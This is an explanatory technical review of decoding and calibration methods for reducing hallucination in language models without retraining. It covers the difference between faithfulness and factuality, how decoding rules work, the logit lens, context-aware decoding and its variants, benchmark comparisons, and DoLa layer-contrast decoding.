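# Faithful decoding and calibration against unsupported output in language models, in English and other languages

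## What is unsupported output, and where can it be reduced without retraining?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of numerical parameters that its developers set by training it on very large collections of text. The result is usually fluent, even when it is wrong. Unsupported output is a statement that neither the source given to the model nor established fact supports, such as an invented court ruling or a date that appears in no document. Most of the literature calls this hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define that as fluent, grammatical text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", which covers two different faults, inaccuracy and lack of evidence.

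Developers can train a model further to reduce such errors, but that takes computing power and access to the parameters. Other remedies leave the parameters unchanged. Faithful decoding changes the rule for choosing each next word so that the text stays closer to a source or to known facts. Calibration adjusts the confidence attached to an answer to match how often such answers are right, so a system can withhold or check the doubtful ones.

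### Faithfulness and factuality

Suppose an old newsletter names Berg as the director of a museum, but Dahl has since taken over. A user pastes the newsletter into a prompt and asks who the director is now. The answer "Berg" is faithful, because it agrees with the supplied source, but it is false. "Dahl" is factual, because it agrees with established fact, but nothing in the newsletter supports it. If the user instead asks who the director is according to the newsletter, "Berg" is correct and "Dahl" is an error. Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses a similar office-holder example to argue that the task determines what a correction should reward. A method that makes the model follow the supplied text more closely improves answers to the question about the newsletter but worsens answers to the question about the current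 director.

The two standards also come apart when an answer is right and says a little more than the source does. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model might name Jane Austen and add that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference answer contains only her name, the date is an addition that the reference cannot confirm, though it may well be true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards down as labelling rules. Break an answer into separate claims and compare each with the reference:

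- The faithfulness rule flags the answer if the reference fails to support any one claim.
- The factual-correctness rule flags the answer if the reference contradicts any claim, or if any specific, checkable claim is false.

Only the faithfulness rule flags the Austen answer. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), then had a person and other language models label each one. The person labeled for factual correctness. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge's labels were closer to the human labels when its instructions described factual correctness rather than faithfulness, and a smaller share of its errors were false alarms. A published hallucination rate therefore depends partly on which rule the judge applied. Their objection applies only to open questions. For a summary of a document, faithfulness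 is usually what people want to measure.

Both rules assume the reference is correct. If the reference is the old newsletter, both rules would flag the true answer, "Dahl", because it contradicts the newsletter.

### How a model turns scores into text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has its own way of cutting text up. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

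p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose the prompt is "The director of the museum is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Berg" with a logit of 3, "Dahl" with 2 and "currently" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Changing T never changes their order, but lowering it to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

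A decoding rule then chooses the token. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such rules (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), divides the classical ones into deterministic and random. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Berg", so it can miss a better sequence that begins with a less probable one. If the best continuation after "Berg" has a probability of 0.3 and the best one after "Dahl" has 0.9, the two-token sequences have probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.23, and greedy decoding misses the second. Beam search keeps several partial sequences and compares their total probabilities, so with two beams it would find the "Dahl" sequence. It suits tasks such as translation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, but its output tends to be repetitive.

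Random rules draw a token according to the probabilities, usually after cutting off the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, the set in the example is "Berg" and "Dahl", and the rule rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 before drawing. The set is small when one token has most of the probability and larger when the probability is spread over many tokens. Under any rule, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

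None of these rules checks the output against a source or a fact. If a trained model puts most of its probability on the name of a former director, greedy decoding will reliably print that name, and sampling will print it most of the time. Faithful decoding addresses this by altering the scores themselves, using some further signal about where each score came from.

### Layers and provisional predictions

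One such signal lies inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds a correction to it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ and F is what that layer computes. Part of the correction comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a position draw on the positions before it. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 48 layers work in turn on a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, one further matrix, the unembedding, converts the 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

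The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so the unembedding can also be applied to the output of earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens. It gives a provisional prediction, the one the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Using an earlier layer this way is also called early exit. In GPT-2, the provisional predictions often made sense well before the final layer. For example, in a passage that continued "model with 175 billion", the middle layers predicted "million" after "175", which was a sensible mistake, while the final layers wrongly predicted a comma.

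Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked the top-ranked token across the layers of four open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) as they continued passages of English Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, such as "the" and "of", compared with 33% in the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top-ranked tokens. In multi-token answers to factual questions, the first token took more layers to emerge than the rest. The fact to be stated therefore seems to be determined relatively late, so it is reasonable to look for factual knowledge in the difference between early and late layers, as the decoding method DoLa does.

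The readout is only an approximation, and in some models it is poor. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. Even where it gave plausible words, it systematically favoured some tokens more than the final layer did. Their tuned lens fits a small correction for each layer so that the readout matches the final prediction as closely as possible. Gupta and colleagues used it for their measurements. Neither lens shows whether a prediction is true. As Huang notes, a token that gains probability from layer to layer may reflect a fact, an instruction, or a mistake in which the model is growing more confident.

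### Where a frozen model's output can change

Huang sorts the remedies that leave the parameters alone by the point at which they act. The museum question passes through all five points.

| Point of change | In the museum example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supplied | A search adds the museum's current staff page to the prompt | Text in and text out |
| Token scores | A decoding rule raises the names that the supplied passage makes more likely | Logits, and for some methods readouts from intermediate layers |
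| Internal states | A program shifts the hidden states while the model is running | Reading and writing hidden states |
| Finished claims | A second pass checks "Berg is the director" and corrects the draft | Text in and text out |
| Decision to answer | The system withholds the name when confidence is too low | Often text alone |

New evidence can supply a fact that the model never learned, which rearranging its scores cannot do. On FreshQA, a set of 500 questions, many about changing facts, adding organised search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy by 47 percentage points under the strict marking scheme, which checks every assertion in the answer. That gain depends on the search finding the right page. If the old newsletter ranks first, relying more on the evidence makes the answer worse.

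Faithful decoding adjusts the model's token scores. Context-aware decoding, for instance, runs the model with and without the passage in the prompt and favours the tokens that the passage made more probable. It can help when the prompt already contains the right passage but the model's training makes a different answer more likely.

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states to push its output in a chosen direction. Lincroft and colleagues show that replacing a single state can change an answer. A model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replaced one intermediate state with the state that the same model had computed for "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer became "Paris". Such edits can therefore control which answer a model gives, but they don't identify which answer is true, and an edit that fixes one answer may spoil others.

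Finished claims can be checked even without access to a model's internals, but the value of the check depends on what new information it uses. A model that reviews its own draft without a new source draws on the same memory that produced the error. Retrieved evidence gives the checker something to compare the draft against, but the checker may rewrite too much. Huang reports a comparison of two editors given the same drafts and evidence. EFEC, which was trained for the task, added 12.9 points to the share of text that the evidence supported, but kept the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which needed no training, added 8.0 points and kept the intent in 90%.

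The last step is deciding whether to answer, and calibration informs that decision. Withholding an answer prevents an error but doesn't provide the correct answer, so a system can look more accurate by answering fewer questions. Accuracy results for systems that withhold answers should therefore include the share of questions answered.

The access column explains which models researchers test. Providers of closed models let customers send and receive text but show them few of the scores. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can get log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, on models that support the option. They can also add a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens. A contrast between two predictions needs a new adjustment at every step and scores for any token that might be chosen, including tokens outside the top 20 of one prediction.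 A developer could slowly approximate it by requesting one token at a time, once for each prediction.

Even that route is unavailable on recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is almost as restricted on Amazon's cloud service, where, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, the temperature must be 1.0 and top-k sampling is not allowed. Researchers therefore test methods that need logits or hidden states mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the models tested have between about 7 and 70 billion parameters. The results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra, and outside researchers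 cannot check this through OpenAI's interface.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Most of these tests are also in English. English, Chinese and Spanish are high-resource languages, meaning that a lot of text is available for training models on them, while low-resource languages have little. The terms refer to the amount of text, not the number of speakers, so Hausa is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers.

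An English result may fail to carry over to other languages for two reasons. First, training data is uneven. A model has had less text from which to learn facts, and even ordinary grammar, in a language like Hausa, so a decoding rule that shifts probability between candidates has worse candidates to choose from. The vocabulary can be uneven too. nostalgebraist describes GPT-2's as mostly English words, which means that text in many other languages breaks into more and smaller pieces. Second, the computation inside a model may lean towards English even when the prompt and the answer are in another language. A method that compares layers might then mistake the switch between languages for the appearance of a fact. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, offers related but weaker evidence. It found legible pieces of words in Latin letters in some readouts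 from the last ten layers. This suggests a bias towards the Latin alphabet, which many languages share, and the study treats it as a sign of what a readout can recover rather than as proof of what drives the output.

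## How does decoding keep an answer tied to a supplied source?

Putting the right passage in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt contains a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, followed by a question about how many the country has won. LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the supplied source contradicts what the model learned in training.

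Most decoding methods for this problem are forms of contrastive decoding. They compare the model's prediction with a less informed reference prediction and favour tokens that are more likely in the model's prediction than in the reference. The methods differ in what they remove to get the reference prediction and in how strongly they apply the difference.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), the method that Shi and colleagues proposed, takes away the passage. At each step the program runs the same model twice, once on the passage and the question and once on the question alone. Write c for the passage, x for the question together with the answer so far, and y for a candidate next token. The ratio of the two probabilities shows how much the passage favours y, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the passage and the token:

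PMI(y; c | x) = log [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]

The PMI is zero when the passage makes no difference to a token and positive when it makes the token likelier. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by the ratio, raised to a power α that the developer chooses:

p_CAD(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]^α

The sign ∝ means that the program must rescale the results so that they add up to one. In logarithms, the right-hand side becomes (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x). A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax cancels such constants, so the program can work on the logits directly:

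p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the passage − α × logits without it]

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. The program can then apply greedy decoding or any sampling rule to the adjusted probabilities.

Some invented logits for the World Cup question show the effect:

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Without the passage | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

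The passage lowers "Two" by 0.5 and raises "Three" by 1.1, but "Two" stays slightly ahead. With α = 1, CAD applies the same shift a second time, which puts "Three" ahead. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Three" would rise from about 0.40 to 0.77. The lead of "Three" over "Two" is 1.6α − 0.4, so any α above 0.25 changes the answer.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. The models have about 3 to 30 billion parameters and are now several generations old. With α = 0.5, CAD improved the summaries of all eight models on all three automatic measures, on two news datasets, CNN-DM and XSUM. For LLaMA-30B on CNN-DM, overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE-L) rose from 25.8 to 31.8. The score from FactKB, an automatic check of whether a summary agrees with its article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

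The gains were larger on NQ-Swap, a set of artificial knowledge conflicts that Longpre and colleagues built in 2021. They started from Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs real search queries with documents that answer them. Where the answer was a name, they replaced it in the document with another name chosen at random, and only the replacement counts as correct. With α = 1, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one, from 9.6 to 37.7.

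FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, had less room to improve. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0 to 77.1 on NQ-Swap but fell from 85.5 to 82.5 on the unaltered questions, where the smaller version also fell, from 81.8 to 80.3. Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to FLAN-T5 having NQ in its training data. The other six models improved on the unaltered questions too, but they started very low. LLaMA-30B answered only 23.8% of them correctly under ordinary decoding, even though each document contained the answer. Some of CAD's gains in these older models therefore came from correcting a general failure to answer from the prompt, which is less common in models trained to follow instructions.

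### Wrong passages and passages that agree

CAD needs two forward passes for every token instead of one. The waiting time doesn't have to double, because the two passes can run in parallel and the prompt without the passage is shorter. The developer still pays for the extra computation on every answer.

A more serious limitation is that nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the World Cup document were a forgery and "Two" were correct, the logits would be the same and CAD would switch to "Three" just as readily. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put CAD and its relatives on a single scale, τ:

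q(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1−τ) × p(y | c, x)^τ

At τ = 0 the model ignores the passage, at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the passage, and values in between blend the two predictions. CAD uses τ = 1 + α, which goes beyond the ordinary prediction. As τ grows, the log-odds between any two tokens shift linearly towards the token that the passage makes relatively more likely, whether the passage is right or wrong.

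To measure this, Jiang and colleagues first asked each of four models the same questions in three wordings without a passage, to find out which facts it knew. They then asked about 400 known facts, each with a passage in which a false name replaced the right one. Llama-3-8B answered 92% correctly without the passage. With it, the model answered 4.5% correctly under greedy decoding and 0.75% under CAD. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, so the false passage itself caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. For models like these, a wrong passage is mainly a retrieval problem, though CAD removes most of the few correct answers that remain.

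CAD can also make a correct answer wrong when the passage is right and the model already knew the fact. Suppose the correct name has a logit of 4.0 both with and without the passage, while another name in the passage has a logit of 2.0 with the passage and −0.5 without it. Ordinary decoding favors the correct name. With α = 1, CAD leaves the correct name at 4.0, because the passage did not change its logit, and raises the other name to 4.5. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) report a real case in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, with a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", Llama-3.1-8B answered "Rashida Jones" under ordinary sampling and "Zooey Rice" under CAD.

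Strong contrast can also damage the form of an answer. At τ = 2, which is CAD with α = 1, Jiang and colleagues saw three failures. Llama-3-8B gave the correct country, Sudan, but then went on copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, giving "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. The last failure is consistent with a weakness Huang describes, in which a very small reference probability can promote a token to which the full model assigns low probability. Some contrastive methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which removes such tokens before applying the contrast.

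### Adjusting the strength of the contrast

Since CAD helps most in a conflict and can do harm without one, the obvious fix is to vary α. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α at every token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passage. This measure compares each prediction with the average of the two. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no likely token in common, so the contrast weakens when the passage makes little difference.

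Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-70B with two sets of altered passages. In NQ-Swap the passage contradicts the known answer. In the other set, NQ-Synth, they rewrote each passage to contain the answer that the model had already given without it. The figures are percentages of exact matches:

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
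| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

CAD gained 28 points on questions that involved a conflict and lost 24 on those that didn't. AdaCAD avoided most of the loss but gave up more than half of the gain. On these figures, AdaCAD scores higher than greedy decoding once about 14% of the questions involve a conflict, and CAD scores higher than AdaCAD only above about 57%. This calculation assumes that the passage is always the source to follow.

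The World Cup example shows why AdaCAD loses part of the gain. The divergence between the two invented predictions is only about 0.08, and changing the answer would take 0.25, so AdaCAD would still output "Two". A small divergence can mean that there is no conflict, or that the passage barely changed the model's prediction when it should have changed it more.

There was also less to gain on ordinary data. With Llama-3-8B, AdaCAD averaged 62.5 over six question-answering sets and greedy decoding averaged 60.4, but AdaCAD's advantage came entirely from NQ-Swap, the set with artificial conflicts. Over the other five sets, AdaCAD averaged 62.6 and greedy decoding 62.9.

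Other methods use entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

- COIECD comes from Yuan, Yang and colleagues, in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024). It sorts candidate tokens by upper and lower bounds based on entropy and applies a weaker contrast to one group than to the other. In tests on LLaMA-2-13B, dropping the lower bound made the answers worse. The upper bound mainly keeps out unlikely tokens.
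- Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) is meant for noisy search results. It gives the passage more weight when the model is unsure without it and less when the passage itself leaves the model unsure. In a case study on LLaMA-2-7B in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024), the weight was 0.35 for a known fact with a noisy passage and 0.81 for an unknown fact with a good one.
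- CoCoA combines three signals: another measure of divergence, the difference in entropy between the two predictions, and how sharply the prediction with the passage favours its top tokens.

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a later method that uses the model's attention patterns to predict conflicts for a whole sentence before they reach the token probabilities. The decoder then sets the contrast to match the severity of the conflicts.

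These signals all measure disagreement or confidence, but none shows which source is right. Jiang and colleagues tried to choose between the sources with a simple rule. If the model's top token has a higher probability with the passage than without it, their decoder shifts towards the passage. Otherwise, it shifts towards what the model learned in training. On the 400 known facts with false passages, this raised exact match from about 5% or less under greedy decoding to between 16 and 33% across the four models. However, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on ordinary NQ questions from 60.4 to 48.4. A convincing false passage can also make the model more confident, and the decoder then favours that passage.

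### Changing the reference prediction

Another way to improve on CAD is to disable part of the model instead of removing the passage. Each transformer layer has parallel attention units called heads, and some of these, the retrieval heads, specialise in copying text from earlier in the prompt. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) produces the reference prediction by switching off the strongest retrieval heads. A head's strength is how often it successfully copies a fact hidden in a long text. The reference model still receives the whole prompt but is worse at looking things up in it. DeCoRe sets α to the entropy of the ordinary prediction, so the contrast grows as the model becomes less certain.

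DeCoRe also helps when the model has to follow an instruction rather than a passage. In MemoTrap, for example, the model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, as in "Better late than early". DeCoRe raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on this task from 65.9% to 74.1%. CAD can also help if its reference prompt leaves out the instruction. Shi and colleagues used it this way to raise LLaMA-30B's MemoTrap score from 25.8 to 50.6. Gema and colleagues did not run CAD on MemoTrap, but they compared the two methods on NQ-Swap, where CAD, which removes the passage from the reference prompt, did better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 60.6 with ordinary decoding, 66.1 with DeCoRe and 74.2 with CAD. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 79.8 with DeCoRe and 84.7 with CAD.

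In November 2026, Lee and colleagues pointed out that CAD takes away two things at once. A typical prompt contains a directive ("Answer the question using the passage"), a sentence about the format of the answer, the passage and the question. A prompt with only the question has lost the passage and the directive that refers to it. Their factorized contrastive decoding (FCD) separates the two. One reference prompt keeps the passage but reverses the directive, telling the model to use its own knowledge and ignore the passage. The other keeps the directive but contains a passage from an unrelated question, much as source-contrastive translation uses an unrelated source sentence. Each difference has its own strength:

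score(y) = ℓ(y) + γ_D [ℓ(y) − ℓ_D(y)] + γ_E [ℓ(y) − ℓ_E(y)]

Here ℓ is the token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D under the reversed directive and ℓ_E under the other passage. Lee and colleagues set γ_D to 1.0 and γ_E to 0.5 after trials on separate questions.

They gave the directive more strength because its effect is more selective. Across six models, replacing the passage changed the probabilities of the tokens that the model produced by a median of 22 times as much as reversing the directive did. But the directive's effect was 59% smaller when the passage agreed with the model than when it contradicted the model, while the passage's effect was only 31% smaller. If the passage and the model's training give the same answer, it makes little difference which one the directive tells the model to use, so a strong contrast on the directive does little harm.

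The six models were four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives their average scores on two sets of passages that contradict known facts and three ordinary sets:

| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Reversed directive only | 66.0 | 74.7 |
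| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

FCD kept nearly all of CAD's gain and improved slightly on ordinary passages. On those passages, it got wrong 3.7% of the answers that sampling had got right, compared with 7.1% for CAD. The gain on contradicting passages ranged from 1.7 points on the smallest Qwen3 to 10.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. FCD took 3.1 times as long as sampling because it processes three prompts in parallel. Using the reversed directive alone requires only two prompts and produced most of the gain.

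A stricter instruction in the prompt to follow the passage, even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge, also helped, with almost no overhead. It raised the NQ-Swap score under ordinary sampling from 56.9 to 60.3. With the same instruction, FCD reached 66.8, so the gains from the prompt and from FCD partly add up. Like CAD, FCD follows false passages as well as true ones, and Lee and colleagues advise developers to check retrieved text before using it.

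### Searching for a supported sentence

A contrastive decoder chooses one token at a time and cannot revise earlier choices. Once the wrong person's name is in the text, better choices of later tokens may only produce, as Huang puts it, "a fluent sentence about the wrong person". Older methods, developed mainly for summaries, evaluate longer stretches of text. Faithfulness-aware beam search ranks its candidates partly by how well the source supports them, as judged by a separate checking program. Lookahead uses the checker earlier. It drafts a likely ending for each candidate token, runs the checker on the draft, and prefers tokens that lead to supported endings. Both methods depend on the checker's accuracy, and lookahead multiplies the computation because it drafts text that it then discards.

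Uncertainty-penalised beam search needs no checker. It lowers the score of candidates that contain high-uncertainty tokens. This can remove guesses, but the method never compares the text with the source, so it doesn't catch memorised errors generated with high confidence. Contrastive decoding with abstention, another relative of CAD, adds the option of giving no answer.

### A test on several kinds of passage

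*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models and three kinds of passage: gold passages that contain the right answer, conflicting passages that contradict what the model learned, and irrelevant ones. Authors usually test a new method on the problem it was designed to solve. Two of the techniques in *CUB*, COIECD and ACD, are contrastive decoders, but CAD was not included. The others are fine-tuning, better prompts, a multi-agent procedure in which the model checks the passage's relevance and its own answer, and two ways of suppressing attention heads.

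For gold and conflicting passages, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the answer that the passage supports. For irrelevant passages, it is the percentage in which the model repeats the answer it gave without a passage, whether or not that answer was right. The passages came from three datasets. CounterFact contains one-sentence facts, such as where someone was born, with the key word changed to create a conflict. NQ has longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, with names replaced to create conflicts. DRUID pairs real claims with evidence from the web, and the model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.

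The scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct show how much depends on the dataset:

| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting | NQ, conflicting | NQ, gold | NQ, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 59.9 | 81.4 | 43.8 |
| Better prompt | 95.3 | 59.9 | 81.4 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 42.0 |
| Multi-agent | 20.6 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 49.2 |
| COIECD | 6.0 | 61.6 | 79.7 | 36.8 |
| ACD | 2.5 | 55.2 | 80.1 | 57.4 |

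No technique scored best on every measure. ACD was designed to withstand irrelevant passages, and on NQ it raised the score for them by 14 to 23 points on all eight models that Hagström and colleagues tested it on. But on seven of the eight it also lowered the score for conflicting passages, by 3 to 11 points. COIECD was designed to follow conflicting passages, but its effect on that score on NQ ranged from −4.9 to +1.7 points. Averaged over the three kinds of passage, all seven techniques had overall gains close to zero on NQ and DRUID. The scores for irrelevant passages are somewhat uncertain, because about 14% of the NQ passages labelled irrelevant led most of the models to the right answer and may have been relevant.

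In the table, a better prompt alone raised the CounterFact score from 4.9 to 95.3 but had no effect on NQ. Similarly, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a better prompt raised the score on conflicting CounterFact passages from 25.7 to 95.6 but lowered the NQ score from 54.2 to 49.2. Part of the reason is that the default CounterFact prompt contained only the sentence to complete, while the prompts for NQ and DRUID already had instructions and worked examples. A technique that appears to resolve knowledge conflicts on CounterFact may therefore only be making up for a poor prompt.

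The passages also differ in how much they influence a model. A bare sentence that places someone's birth in the wrong country gives a model little reason to set aside a well-established fact. When Hagström and colleagues asked models whether such passages were relevant, the models often judged them irrelevant because they contradicted known facts. A longer Wikipedia paragraph already has more influence under ordinary decoding, so changing the decoding method has less to add.

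DRUID is difficult for a different reason, because the correct answer for many of its conflicting passages is that the evidence is insufficient, and the model has to reason about the passage to reach that answer. Contrastive decoding amplifies whatever effect the passage has already had on the token scores, so it also amplifies any misreading of the evidence. COIECD's effect on these passages ranged from a gain of 14 points on GPT-2 XL to a loss of 11 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

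### CAD in later tests

Several other groups have run CAD again while testing their own methods, all on English text. Three of them used both altered and unaltered passages:

| Test | Model | Altered passages | Unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AdaCAD) | Llama-3-8B | 47.8 → 77.9 | 44.6 → 36.0 |
| Gema and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.6 → 74.2 | 69.7 → 69.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six models | 60.3 → 68.1 | 74.7 → 72.6 |

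The first two rows use NQ-Swap and NQ, and the third averages several sets. The gain on altered passages appears every time, so the central claim of the 2023 paper has held up on newer models. The gain on unaltered passages has not held up, and Jiang and colleagues found an even larger loss there, from 31.6 to 14.8 on NQ with Llama-3-8B.

Part of the disagreement about unaltered passages probably comes from the scoring. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, whereas Jiang and colleagues required an exact match. Llama-3-8B tends to give the right name and then copy more of the passage, which is an error only under the second rule. Training also matters, since the large losses occurred on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. These groups were also promoting rival methods, and a fixed α of 1 may not be the best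 setting for CAD. Even when Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each of five ordinary datasets, however, CAD averaged 59.2 with Llama-3-8B, below greedy decoding at 62.9.

Short answers about names are also a narrow test. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) applied CAD to longer answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three of its authors also co-wrote the original CAD paper, so this was not an independent replication. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several answers, the model received statements drawn from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. CAD raised the share of correct short answers included in the model's responses from 52.5% to 56.2%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

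In two further tests, a larger model drafted and checked a list of claims, and the smaller model wrote the final answer from them. CAD raised the combined score for precision and completeness from 13.5 to 17.5 on questions with many correct answers. On a task of naming people born in a given place, factual precision fell from 65.9% to 63.6%, well within the margin of error. He and colleagues also trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model to write only from supplied claims. It scored 61.5% on ASQA and 86.0% on the birthplace task, so retraining scored considerably higher than CAD on both tasks.

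## How does decoding draw out facts the model already holds?

Context-aware decoding (CAD) needs a passage, but many questions come without one, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. It may have learned the right answer and still give a wrong one because a more familiar name scores slightly higher. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question whose correct answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a likely next word at every layer of the model, while the probability of "Olympia" rises from the lower layers to the higher ones. The paper's method, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, favours words whose probability rises in this way. Like CAD, it subtracts a reference prediction, but it takes that prediction from an earlier layer of the same model, working on the same prompt.

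### DoLa step by step

For each new token, the program runs the model once and then does four things:

1. It applies the unembedding to a set of earlier layers, as the logit lens does, so that each layer j gives a provisional prediction qⱼ. The final layer, N, gives the ordinary prediction q_N.
2. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between q_N and each provisional prediction, and picks the layer M with the largest divergence.
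3. It removes every token that is too unlikely at the final layer. This is the plausibility constraint.
4. It scores the remaining tokens by the logarithm of the ratio between their final and early probabilities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

keep y only if q_N(y) ≥ α × max_w q_N(w)

score(y) = log [ q_N(y) / q_M(y) ]

The constraint compares token probabilities from the final layer. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token stays only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the top token. This α is a cut-off, whereas CAD's α sets the strength of the contrast.

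Some invented probabilities for the Washington question show why the constraint is necessary:

| | Early layer | Final layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| "Olympia" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| "zinc" | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 5.30 |

Ranking by the log-ratio alone would select "zinc", because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. The constraint removes "zinc" because its probability of 0.0002 is less than a tenth of 0.35. If no other token passes, "Olympia" gets a probability of about 0.84, whereas ordinary greedy decoding would have printed "Seattle".

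The constraint also keeps easy words from being replaced by unlikely ones. If "the" has a probability of 0.94 at the early layer and 0.95 at the final layer, its log-ratio is almost zero, so without the constraint nearly any token whose probability rose between the layers would score higher. But the other tokens share the remaining 0.05 at the final layer, so none can reach the cutoff of 0.095, and "the" is the only candidate left.

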